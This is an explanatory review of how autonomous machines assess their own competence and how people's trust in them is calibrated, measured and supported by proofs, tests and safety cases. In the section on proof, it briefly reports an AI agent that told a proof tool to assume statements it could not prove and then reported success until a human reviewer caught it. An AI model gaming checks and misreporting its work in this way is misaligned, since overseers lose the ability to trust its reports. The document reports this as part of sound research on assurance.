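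The label a score receives depends on who set the cutoffs. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) uses the scale from −1 to 1 and reserves "very good" for scores of at least 0.75. By its cutoffs, the original ten runs' score of 0.53 is "good".

Two of the published formulas also fail as printed. The 2022 version multiplies the probability of each reward by the reward itself, instead of by the reward's distance from the threshold, and leaves out the logarithm. With the threshold at zero, as in that study, the upper moment can't be negative and the lower one can't be positive, so their ratio is never above zero. The printed formula turns every such ratio into a score between 0 and 1, so a robot certain to fail would score 0 and report "fair" confidence, and no robot could report "bad".

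The 2024 version measures distances from the threshold but again omits the logarithm, so its score can't fall below 0.5. But the robot in that study reported "very bad" confidence, so its software must have used a different conversion from the printed one. The 2024 formula also adds 1 to each early margin, so that a run landing exactly on the threshold counts in the robot's favour. With the 1 added and the logarithm restored, the ten runs score 90/115, or 0.78. Changing 80 seconds to 85 gives exactly 0.75, which falls in the printed ranges for both "good" and "very good".

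### Confidence is not the chance of success

In the example, eight of the ten simulated runs beat the limit, so the estimated chance of success is 80%. It is still 80% after the slowest run changes from 80 to 85 seconds, although the label drops. Outcome assessment combines how often the robot succeeds with how far it succeeds or fails, and the two can pull hard in opposite directions:

| Simulated times, with a 60-second limit | Runs in time | Score (0 to 1) | Label |
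|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 80% | 0.77 | very good |
| The same, with 85 in place of 80 | 80% | 0.73 | good |
| One run of 30 seconds, nine of 61 | 10% | 0.77 | very good |
| Nine runs of 59 seconds, one of 90 | 90% | 0.23 | very bad |

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately high score can mean either that small gains are likely and large losses rare, or that small losses are likely and a large gain is possible. The weighting makes sense if every second of delay is about equally bad. But if the robot is carrying something to a train that leaves after 60 seconds, the robot in the third row will almost certainly miss the train while reporting very good confidence.

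If the method counts runs instead of adding up margins, UPM / (UPM + LPM) becomes the fraction of runs that succeed. Israelsen and colleagues recommend this version, which uses what economists call the Omega ratio, for tasks that either succeed or fail. People can also check its forecasts against results, since tasks with a forecast of 80% should succeed about 80% of the time. A supervisor who sees only the words "very good confidence" can't tell whether the method counted runs or added up margins.

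The number of simulations matters too. Conlon and colleagues ran 100 for each task in 2022, but only ten in 2024, when the robot had to use a detailed simulator. If a serious failure has a 10% chance of occurring in any run, ten runs will include no such failure about 35% of the time. If all ten runs then beat the limit, even by only a second, the score is 1, which stands for total confidence.

A good planner can get a low score if the task is hard. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a doughnut delivery 10,000 times with an optimal policy. They set the threshold at zero points, which the truck meets if it arrives within about ten steps without being caught. The gang caught the truck in slightly more than half of the runs, so the score was negative. No other policy would have done better on average, so the useful response would have been to delay the delivery or choose another route network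 rather than replace the planner.

### Comparing the planner with a better one

Outcome assessment can't distinguish a hard task from a bad plan, and solver quality is meant to do so. Israelsen and colleagues measure it by comparing the machine's plan with that of a "trusted solver", which has more time and computing power than the machine has in the field. The ideal comparison would be with the best possible plan, but if the machine had that plan, it would use it.

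Researchers first run a trusted solver on a set of training tasks, simulate its plans and record the rewards. They then train a statistical model to predict those rewards from features of the task, such as the number of intersections. When the machine gets a new task, it simulates its own plan and compares the rewards with those predicted for the trusted solver, without having to run that solver.

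The comparison uses the Hellinger distance, a measure of how little two probability distributions overlap. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. To turn this distance into a useful score, a plus or minus sign is added to show which solver has the higher average reward, and a scaling factor shrinks differences that are trivial for the kind of task. If one solver reliably earns 1 point and the other 2, their distributions hardly overlap, but the difference means little when rewards range from −1,000 to 1,000.

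The final score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means that the machine's solver does as well as the trusted one. In one of the paper's artificial examples, the machine's solver earned less on average and its results varied more. It scored 0.667 when rewards across all tasks had a range of 5, and 0.002 when they had a range of 0.05. (The printed formulas need correcting here as well. The sign favours the worse solver, and a division by 5 should apparently be a multiplication, since otherwise the score hardly moves from 1.)

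The score depends on how good the trusted solver is, so a planner can score above 1 either because it is excellent or because the trusted solver did badly on that kind of task. Both solvers also plan with the same model of the world. If that model omits a washed-out bridge, both may send the truck across it, and the machine will still get a good score for solver quality.

### Detecting a stale forecast

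A forecast made before departure can go out of date on the way, when debris falls or the ground is softer than expected. Because the simulations behind it are slow to repeat, Conlon and colleagues use a fast check to decide when a new forecast is worth the time.

The check relies on the surprise index. For any observation, this is the total probability that the model gave to outcomes less likely than the one observed:

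> SI(e) = probability, under the model, of an outcome less likely than e

Suppose the model predicts the robot's distance along its path after ten seconds as a normal distribution with a mean of 4 metres and a standard deviation of half a metre. If the robot is at exactly 4 metres, the index is 1, because every other position was less likely. At 4.5 metres it is 0.32, and at 5 metres it is 0.05. The index is close to a p-value, in that a small number suggests that the observation didn't come from the predicted distribution.

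While simulating the task, the robot stores its predictions for each moment of the drive, then compares them with its sensor readings as it drives. The designer chooses which quantities to monitor, such as the three coordinates of the robot's position, and the lowest surprise index among them becomes the model-quality score. If this score falls below a set threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current state, reports a new outcome assessment and replaces the stored predictions. The index shows that something has changed, and the new simulations are supposed to show whether the change is for better or worse.

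Taking the lowest of several scores makes false alarms more likely. With a perfect model, a threshold of 0.05 and three unrelated quantities, about 14% of checks would trigger an unnecessary new forecast. Using the lowest score can also miss readings that are ordinary individually but wrong in combination, such as a spacecraft's altitude and speed. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute a single index for several measurements that jointly follow a normal distribution. In tests on a simulated spacecraft steered by a reinforcement-learning agent, the index could indicate how well the craft was following its required orbit. The index needs only predictions and measurements, so it works even if nobody can interpret the program that chooses the actions.

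### Tests in simulation and on a real robot

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) first tested the event-triggered method on a simulated delivery robot. The robot chose among three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid with craters that damaged it and dust that disturbed its movements. One version picked a destination at random. A second picked the one with the highest outcome assessment at the start. A third did the same, but reassessed whenever the visible craters or dust gave a surprise index below 0.05. Each version attempted 100 deliveries on a fixed map and 100 on a map whose obstacles moved after ten steps.

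On the fixed map, both kinds of self-assessment led to significantly more deliveries than random choice, and the two did not differ. On the changing map, the version that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than either other version. In a separate test, the machine's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished. Reports of improvement are valuable because a supervisor who hears only about problems has no cue to hand control back to the machine.

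The 2024 experiments used a wheeled robot in a space of 4 by 10 metres, both in simulation and in a laboratory. Conlon and colleagues compared a robot whose model included a patch of difficult ground, a robot whose model lacked that patch, and a robot whose path was unexpectedly blocked. They ran each case 20 times in each setting. As they had predicted, average model quality was lower when the robot met something that its model lacked:

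| | Accurate model | Unexpected rough ground | Unexpected obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Real robot | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

When the real robot drove over sandbags, its score fell much less than the simulated robot's did on rough ground. The real robot's score averaged 0.60, so a threshold near zero might never have triggered a new forecast, although the score could have dipped briefly without changing the average much.

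The accurate model's high scores, around 0.9, mean that its predictions were much wider than they needed to be and that the robot almost always stayed near their centre. If the predictions had exactly the right spread, the surprise index for a single quantity would average 0.5, and the lowest of three would average less. Conlon and colleagues set a minimum spread in some of their tests so that an overconfident simulator would not keep triggering new forecasts. The drawback is that a robot with vague predictions can stray a long way before the index registers any surprise.

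They also tried seven thresholds in simulation, from 0, which never triggers a new outcome assessment, to 1, which triggers one almost constantly. Higher thresholds reduced error (r = −0.75) but raised the share of time the robot spent assessing itself (r = 0.86). A check of model quality took 0.003 seconds on average, while a new outcome assessment took 46 seconds. The researchers did not count assessment time towards the robot's 60-second limit for the drive. On a real mission, one new assessment could use up most of that limit.

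"Error" in this test meant disagreement with a robot that repeated its outcome assessment at every step using the same simulator. The result shows that occasional reassessment can approximate constant reassessment, but not how often either method's forecasts came true.

Finally, Conlon and colleagues ran ten demonstrations with a human supervisor. Someone placed a cardboard box in the real robot's path. The robot stopped, its observations diverged from its predictions, and after new simulations it reported very bad confidence. The supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control. The robot then reported very good confidence and reached the goal. This time the 100-second limit included assessment time. But the supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what the reports meant, so the demonstrations show that the system works but not whether it would help anyone else.

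### When the model is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that the machine tests its plan with the same model it used to make the plan. An error in the model that leads to a bad plan will often make the plan look good. Suppose the robot in the worked example is about to cross ground that halves its speed, and its model doesn't include this. The simulated times are still 40 to 80 seconds, and the robot still reports very good confidence. The real times would be 80 to 160 seconds, so it would miss the limit every time. Running more simulations would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

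*A Factor-Based Framework* compares a machine's self-assessment with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something, such as an aircraft, from noisy measurements. The filter calculates a margin of error for each estimate, and engineers trust that margin once they have checked it against simulations and real sensor data. If the filter's assumptions don't fit the situation, its margin of error is wrong too. By analogy, a robot's confidence is trustworthy to the extent that its model has passed similar checks.

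Monitoring model quality is such a check, and it answers part of the objection. The slowed robot falls behind its predicted positions, the surprise index drops, and the supervisor can learn that something is wrong well before the 60 seconds are up. But the robot can't work out a correct forecast from surprise alone. Suppose it expected the drive to take 50 seconds, but after 20 seconds it has covered a fifth of the distance instead of two fifths. If it simulates the rest of the drive with the same model, it will predict another 40 seconds, for a total of 60, because the model still assumes the expected speed. At the robot's actual speed, the drive will take 100 seconds.

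To make a better forecast, the robot has to correct its model. In the test of thresholds, it had a sensor that could identify both the rough ground and the wall, and it added each to its simulator on detecting it. The real robot's camera identified obstacles by markers placed on them. The 2023 simulation also made the task easier, because the robot's model of its own movement was exactly right and only its map was out of date. When the simulated robot couldn't sense the rough ground, Conlon and colleagues measured the fall in model quality but not whether a new forecast would have been better. They recognize that detection is a weak point, because a cardboard box and a concrete block can look the same size to a sensor, but a robot can drive over only the box.

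A display should therefore show model quality next to outcome assessment, as the one in their demonstrations did. "Good confidence" means little when the model behind it has just failed, and a supervisor who sees both can discount the forecast even if the robot can't repair it. The robot can still miss errors that don't affect anything the designer chose to monitor. If it tracks only its position, its predictions will look accurate until it drives into an unseen crater. In the 2023 simulation, Conlon and colleagues had the robot monitor the craters in view, which warned it before it reached them, but someone had to know beforehand that craters mattered.

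Monitoring also comes too late to help a supervisor decide whether to send the machine out. For that decision, past experience looks like the most promising of the five scores, because it can draw on evidence from outside the simulator. If a truck's software predicted an 80% chance of success for each of fifty deliveries and the truck completed only twenty, the next prediction of 80% should be lowered, whatever the simulations show. This is one of the two scores the group has yet to turn into general working software, and it would be least useful on unfamiliar tasks, where the model is also most likely to be wrong.

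The objection becomes more serious when the machine acts on its estimate without a person reviewing it first. Some robots, for example, adjust their own level of autonomy. Competence-aware systems, developed by Basich and colleagues, learn from human feedback when to act alone and when to ask for approval or hand over control. Approvals and interventions can teach such a robot about failures that its own model doesn't contain. But this feedback is only as informative as the person giving it, and a supervisor who approves everything will teach the robot that it can safely work alone.

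## What makes an assurance sound?

Self-assessment gives a machine something to report, but a report can deserve belief in several senses. People judge assurances by at least seven standards, often without saying which one they mean:

1. The assurance is true.
2. Its confidence is calibrated, so that about 80% of the cases given 80% succeed.
3. It separates the cases that are likely to go well from those that aren't.
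4. It states the conditions it covers.
5. It rests on evidence that the system did not merely generate about itself.
6. The user can understand it in time to act.
7. It improves reliance.

The last standard is an assurance's effect on the people who use it, and an assurance can meet the other standards without meeting this one. A supervisor who habitually adds ten points to every figure will make better decisions with a display that reads ten points too low than with an accurate one, but the low display will mislead a colleague who believes the figures as shown.

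A sound assurance has to be true, but truth alone isn't enough. A coding agent can truthfully report that all the tests passed even though the program is broken, because no test covered the broken part. The user then wrongly concludes that the program works, a mistake that a note on what the tests covered might have prevented. Probabilities are harder to call true or false. If a plan with a stated 80% chance of success fails, the 80% may still have been right, and only a long run of cases can show whether such figures are reliable.

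### Calibration is not enough

Suppose a user has 100 tasks and can hand each one to a machine or do it by hand. A success by the machine earns 10 points, a failure costs 30, and manual work earns 2. If the machine's chance of success is p, relying on it earns on average

> 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

which is more than 2 only when p is above 80%. On half of the tasks the machine succeeds 95% of the time, and on the other half 65%.

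A display that reads "80%" for every task is perfectly calibrated, since the machine would complete 80 of the 100, but it is useless. At exactly 80%, delegating a task is worth the same as doing it by hand, so a user who can't tell the tasks apart can expect 200 points whatever they do. If the display distinguishes the two halves, the user can delegate the first 50 tasks for an average of 8 points each, do the rest by hand for 2 each, and expect 500 points in total.

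| Reading on the easier and harder tasks | Calibrated? | What a user who believes it does | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | yes | has no reason to prefer either | 200 |
| 95% and 65% | yes | delegates the easier half | 500 |
| 90% and 70% | no | delegates the easier half | 500 |
| 60% and 40% | no | does everything by hand | 200 |
| 99% and 90% | no | delegates everything | 200 |

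The last four displays have the same discrimination, which is the ability to tell good cases from bad. Users of the last two could learn from experience which reading means "go ahead". Experience would not help with the constant 80%, because it reads the same in every case.

Calibration still matters because it lets people use a displayed number when they have no track record to go by or when the stakes change. If a failure lost 90 points instead of 30, relying on the machine would be worthwhile only above 92%. A user who saw 90% on the display would then wrongly return to manual work on tasks where the machine succeeds 95% of the time.

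Statisticians have long known that calibration is a weak condition. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) points out that a constant prediction equal to the average satisfies it. *Beyond calibration* (2022) shows that a calibrated classifier's scores can differ from the true probability in every case, as the constant 80% does here. Conversely, a model that performs poorly on average can still be useful. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that answers yes-or-no questions no better than a coin toss overall. If an explanation reveals which kinds of question it tends to get right, users can still trust it on those.

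A common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The display reading 95% and 65% scores 0.73. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) collected published AUROC scores for language models answering factual questions and found that most fell between 0.70 and 0.85, although some of those models, such as GPT-4, are now old.

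They also simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of its correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it became negligible only from 0.95. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on the stakes. In the example above, the user who delegates only the easier half gives up about 41% of the machine's potential successes but more than doubles the expected return.

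Users also know things that the machine doesn't, and a calibrated confidence value may combine badly with that knowledge. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that in some situations a rational person can never make the best decisions from calibrated confidence values. It proposes aligning the machine's confidence with the person's. Roughly, when both are more confident, the outcome should not be less likely. Across four real tasks, better alignment was associated with better decisions. A follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), proves that perfect alignment also lets people learn more efficiently how best to use the advice.

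Even when a model's confidence is a good signal of its accuracy, its answers can fail to convey that confidence to the user. In the experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people's confidence in a model's answers was generally less well calibrated than the model's own and less reliable in distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the style of explanation to the model's confidence.

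### Trust with the right cause

A user's trust can match a system's ability by coincidence, so Jacovi and colleagues ask what caused the trust. They call a specific thing the user expects the system to do, such as diagnosing correctly or treating two groups equally, a "contract". A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness caused it, so that changing the system's ability would in principle change the trust.

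Programs with polished interfaces often work well, because a large budget pays for both the interface and the model. But users who trust a program for its interface will trust it just as much after someone ruins the model, so their trust is unwarranted even while the program works. Supervisors' trust in a convoy display that reads 95% every night is unwarranted for the same reason.

Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the system better or worse, and measuring it again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a system reasons and finding that it matches one's idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from seeing how the system behaves, and amounts to trust in the person or method that evaluated it. A good test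 score supports extrinsic trust only if the test cases resemble those the user will face and the score measures what the user cares about.

Extrinsic trust explains why evidence from outside the system matters. Yona and colleagues want language models to express "faithful uncertainty", in which "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. A model can do this because it depends only on the model's internal state, and it would show users which answers are close to guesses. But a model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it consistently and report high confidence. The model can't detect these "honest mistakes", as Yona and colleagues call them, just as a robot can't detect every error in its own simulator, so a user needs another source to catch them.

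Warranted trust can still be far too high or too low. Suppose a planner's success rate drops from 95% to 40%, and its supervisor's estimate of that rate drops from 95% to 90%. The planner's ability affected the supervisor's trust, so some of that trust was warranted, but the supervisor now expects more than twice as many successes as will occur. The causal test therefore needs a second test alongside it, which compares how much trust changes with how much it should change.

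### Rival meanings of "appropriate trust"

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 papers and found the field using one term for several ideas and several terms for one idea. They sort the main terms by whether they describe what a user believes, intends or does:

| Term | What it describes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
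| Appropriate trust | belief | The user's view of the system's trustworthiness matches the truth |
| Calibrated trust | belief | The same match, reached by correcting errors over repeated use |
| Warranted trust | belief | The system's trustworthiness caused the trust |
| Contractual trust | belief | The user believes the system will keep a contract, rightly or wrongly |
| Well-placed trust | intention | The user's plan to rely on the system suits its trustworthiness |
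| Justified trust | action | What the user does suits the system's trustworthiness |

Their example is Mary, who has a good GPS and doubts its accuracy but plans to use it because she doesn't know the route. Her trust is well placed, but it isn't appropriate, because she underestimates the GPS. If she follows it all the way, her trust is also justified. If she recognizes a landmark halfway and switches it off, her low opinion of it has affected what she does.

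On a single trip, only Mary's behaviour matters, and she relies on the GPS appropriately as long as she keeps it on. Her mistaken belief becomes a problem when her alternatives change, as they do at the landmark. An assurance that corrects her behaviour on an unfamiliar road, but not her belief, may therefore fail her when she knows part of the way.

Other authors define appropriate trust by results. One definition in the review is the fraction of tasks in which people used a model's correct prediction or rejected an incorrect one. In the 100-task example, a user who delegates everything scores 80%, because the machine succeeds 80 times. A user who delegates only the easier half scores 65%, with about 47.5 successes accepted and 17.5 failures avoided. The first user scores higher even though they can expect only 200 points and the second can expect 500, because the definition counts a missed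 success and an accepted failure as equally bad.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses lawyers' use of AI, separately measures how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The user who delegates everything accepts all of the correct output and catches none of the incorrect output, while the selective user accepts 59% of the correct output and catches about 88% of the incorrect output. Which result is better depends on the consequences of rejecting correct output and of accepting incorrect output. Calculating these rates requires a record of which outputs were correct, in addition to a log of approvals and rejections. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that careful approval looks the same as rubber-stamping in such a log.

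### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Several works published in 2026 question whether researchers should aim for calibrated trust. Benk and Sokol's *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) makes the broadest case. In its example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog, with a storm coming. A decision tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was accurate and the hiker's trust was calibrated, but nobody had considered whether the hiker needed the shortest path or should wait for the fog to clear.

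Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust takes three things for granted:

- Someone can say which outputs are correct.
- The benchmark stays fixed, although advice may change what a person wants.
- The goals and options are settled before the machine is consulted.

These assumptions hold in what decision theorists call small worlds, where people can list the possible states and consequences, but not in large worlds, where people must also work out what the problem is.

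One reply is that calibration needs a better formal basis. Guo and colleagues, whom Benk and Sokol cite, measure reliance against an ideal user who knows the value of each outcome and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once the decision problem is well defined. They're right, and the 100 tasks above are a small world in this sense, with three payoffs fixed in advance. But their hiker's main problem was that the assurance didn't state its scope. "Shorter, but shelter not considered" would have been equally accurate and much more useful. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems, so the disagreement is over how many real decisions are well defined.

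A second criticism is that the usual definition compares a person's trust with a system's trustworthiness, but the two have no common unit. It isn't clear whether four out of five on a questionnaire is too much trust in a system that is right 80% of the time. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes software that tried to correct users' trust during use by comparing estimates of trust and trustworthiness. Because of how it measured the two, the software classed every session as undertrust before the user had done anything. *CRiDiT* suggests that designers compare the evidence behind the two estimates instead.

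Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) add in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust in AI is "not one thing" and varies with the system, the person and the context, which makes a single score even harder to interpret. Kahr and Bernstein's *Enough With Trust!* goes further and proposes that research on AI-supported decisions move beyond trust as its central concept, according to the University of Zurich's *Paper accepted at AlpCHI'26*.

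People may also check a system's work for reasons unrelated to trust. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots daily, and found no detectable link between how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and how often they double-checked them (r = 0.01). Each measure was a single question about the person's own habits. Excluding five people who had given the same answer to every question changed the correlation to −0.12. This was still not statistically significant, but the change shows that the exact figure is unreliable. Checking even a trusted source can make sense when it takes little effort. Respondents also checked selectively: 68% said they always verified facts, while 37% said the same of creative ideas. This seems a sensible way to focus on errors that matter, and an overall trust score would not capture it.

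Surprisingly, practising with a miscalibrated model can improve people's own calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They judged alone, practised with a model that was right 94% of the time, then judged alone again. During practice, one group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected, well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only yes-or-no verdicts. Between the two rounds alone, the first group's average calibration error fell by 0.020 to 0.041, while the other groups' hardly changed.

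The novices were right only about 70% of the time, so certainty that suited the model would have been far too high for them. The cautious display probably worked by making them more cautious in general, since their ability to tell the cells apart did not improve credibly more than the other groups'. This is good evidence that the best signal for teaching may differ from the best description of the model. The experiment did not test whether people knew when to accept the model's advice, so it doesn't show that a miscalibrated display is better for someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

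Exact calibration can't be necessary for the best decisions, because the display reading 90% and 70% leads to them even though both numbers are wrong. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) therefore claims too much when it calls calibration a necessary condition for the most appropriate decision. The paper also reports that its method for indicating when to trust an AI earned higher rewards on data from earlier studies, and the method may well be useful.

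Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, share Lee and See's aim of appropriate rather than maximum trust, and treat "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. They collected 938 survey responses from people who had watched short videos about facial recognition in policing or payments. They did not measure how reliable those systems were, so the responses can't show whether anyone trusted them too much.

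### What hard assurances add

Proofs, certified tests and other hard assurances provide evidence that doesn't depend on the system's self-assessment. A test shows what a program does with particular inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets a specification for every input the specification covers.

Engineers often combine such evidence in an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim is about safety. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the usual building blocks, which for the convoy vehicle might look like this:

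- **Claim:** the vehicle can stop within 20 metres on every road in the network.
- **Evidence:** it did so in 200 braking tests on a gravel track.
- **Argument:** braking distance depends on speed, weight and surface, and the tests covered the full range of speeds and weights.
- **Side claim:** the roads in the network have the same surface as the track.
- **Defeater:** the tests took place in dry weather, and it may rain.

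Defeaters are doubts that could undermine the case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks engineers to look for them and record how they dealt with each, because people building a safety case tend to notice what supports it. It also reports that conventional cases have worked poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Some doubts always remain, and nobody has set a general threshold for when the evidence is strong enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that this is because the threshold depends on the use, for example on how much harm a failure could do.

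A thorough assurance case can still prove little. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what has already been decided. They criticize recent safety cases for the most capable AI models on two main grounds. First, one template claims that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the two. Second, many of these cases begin only when the model is finished, and conclude that it is safe to release because testing found no serious problem. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, can point to decisions throughout the design that made an engine safe, with testing as one step among many.

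Runtime monitors extend hard assurance into use. A monitor is a separate and usually simpler program that watches a system and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system leaves its permitted limits. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes work on an architecture of sensors, guards and monitors for this purpose. If rain starts to fall on the convoy's route, a monitor could tell the supervisor that the braking tests no longer apply. Such a warning makes up for a weakness that Israelsen and Ahmed see in most hard assurances, which are often hard for users to relate to and seldom help them adjust their trust in real time. But runtime monitoring, like the monitoring of model quality, misses anything that nobody thought to check.

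### Proof and the user's question

A program can meet its specification and still not do what the user needs. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software, including encryption and a secure messaging program. A proof tool proved all 49,280 statements required of it, but the software still contained real defects.

In one part, an agent had swapped two items in the formula for deriving encryption keys. Nobody had specified their order, so no proof covered it and every proof succeeded. The initial exchange with another computer also succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, a widely used program written independently. In another part, an encoding routine was right for the smallest version of a scheme but wrong for the larger ones, and only standard test data for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

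"Proved" also meant different things in different parts of the collection. For a few components it meant that the code computes the right function, but for most it meant only that the code won't fail with errors such as reading outside its memory. Even these guarantees assume that the compiler translates the source code into machine code correctly.

A sound assurance needs independence as much as rigour. Philipp notes that an agent which writes both a program and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both, and that OpenSSH was a useful check because it didn't share the agent's assumptions. The proof tool was also independent, but the agents wrote most of the specifications. Once, an agent told the tool to assume statements that it couldn't prove and then reported success, but a human reviewer caught it.

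Larger studies suggest that faulty specifications are common. *SWE-Proof* (2026) provides formal specifications for solutions to 500 real software problems. Formal methods found inputs that produced wrong results in a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 fixes that had passed the ordinary tests. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85% to 95%. But when a specification was faulty, it usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

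*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified programs in the proof language Lean, tested AI models on 81 flawed specifications. Claude produced a program and a valid proof for 34 of them, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi for 24. Claude succeeded on 13 of the 17 specifications that were too weak, for example because they omitted a constraint, but on only 21 of the other 64. A specification that demands too little is easier to satisfy, so a valid proof is least informative when the specification omits something important. Comparing the specifications with what they were meant to require exposed more of the flaws than attempting the proofs did.

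Someone therefore has to read the specification and check that it describes what the user wants, and a convoy supervisor with only minutes to decide cannot do this. Suppose engineers prove that the vehicle never enters a road where a ground sensor has been triggered. The sensors cover only parts of the road network, so the proof would still be valid if the pursuer caught the convoy on a road without sensors. The supervisor may nonetheless take the proof to mean that the vehicle will avoid the pursuer.

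## How is trust in machines measured, and what affects it most?

Researchers measure trust in a machine by using questionnaires to assess people's attitudes toward it or by observing how much they rely on it. The two often differ. Most of the evidence on what causes trust comes from questionnaires, so it is a better guide to people's opinions of a machine than to how they will use it.

### Asking people

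Three questionnaires are especially common, and they measure different things. The oldest, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has twelve statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and most of the others express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers usually reverse the distrust scores and average all twelve, which treats distrust as the exact opposite of trust. But a convoy supervisor can find the planner dependable and still be wary of it when the sensors are malfunctioning. Some statements are also poorly suited to simple machines. Hardly anyone would call an assembly-line robot "deceptive", so it gets a top score on that item whether or not it works.

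Respondents to Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction) estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for instance, "function successfully" or "have errors". Researchers can compare some of these estimates with the robot's record, which they can't do with a rating of five out of seven. But in the full 40-item version, respondents also estimate how often the robot will be "friendly", for which there is no record.

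Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separates trust in a machine's performance from moral trust. People rate how well words such as "reliable", "skilled", "ethical" and "sincere" describe the machine, or mark a word as not fitting. The drawback is that the average for "sincere" comes only from people who think a machine can be sincere.

Small differences in score may mean little on any of these scales. Beltrão and colleagues gave people a nine-item questionnaire covering competence, benevolence, risk and the legal or other protections around a technology. They also asked people to rate their trust by choosing one of seven phrases, the lowest being "I completely do not trust it". In one of their two studies, people who chose neighbouring phrases did not always have significantly different questionnaire scores, so the researchers merged the seven levels into four.

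Trust is also harder to measure in teams. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) tests existing questionnaires in teams of people and autonomous agents, because questions written for human colleagues or ordinary automation may miss what is particular to such teams. For example, if one drone in a group of four keeps failing, a question about "the system" won't show whether people have lost trust in that drone or in all of them.

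Researchers usually ask people to rate their trust only once, at the end of a task. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) argue in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that this hides changes during the task and gives too much weight to its beginning and end. When they tracked trust as people worked with a robot, they found that early failures caused drops in trust that a final rating would have missed.

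### Watching people

The main behavioural measures are whether people accept a machine's advice, how soon and how often they take over from it, and whether they check its work. For numerical advice, researchers often calculate how far a person moves towards the machine's answer:

> weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (machine's answer − first answer)

If someone first values an apartment at $1.0 million, then settles on $1.3 million after seeing the model's estimate of $1.4 million, they have given that estimate a weight of 0.75.

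Counting how often people agree with a machine is less informative than counting how often they change their answers after seeing its advice. If a person and a machine are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same answer 68% of the time even if the person never looks at the machine's. Researchers can count changes by collecting the person's answer before showing the advice.

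Behaviour also depends on things other than trust, such as workload, and an activity log doesn't show why a supervisor took over or left the robot in control.

### When trust and behaviour diverge

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies with students at Cameron University. The students decided whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Israelsen and Ahmed draw on this work for their point that feedback can raise trust in a machine without increasing its use.

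This pattern can be rational. A student may believe that they spot the soldier 85% of the time and that the aid does so 70% of the time. If feedback raises their estimate of the aid to 80%, they will report more trust in it but still have good reason to prefer their own judgement. Their reliance would change only once they thought the aid was more accurate than they were.

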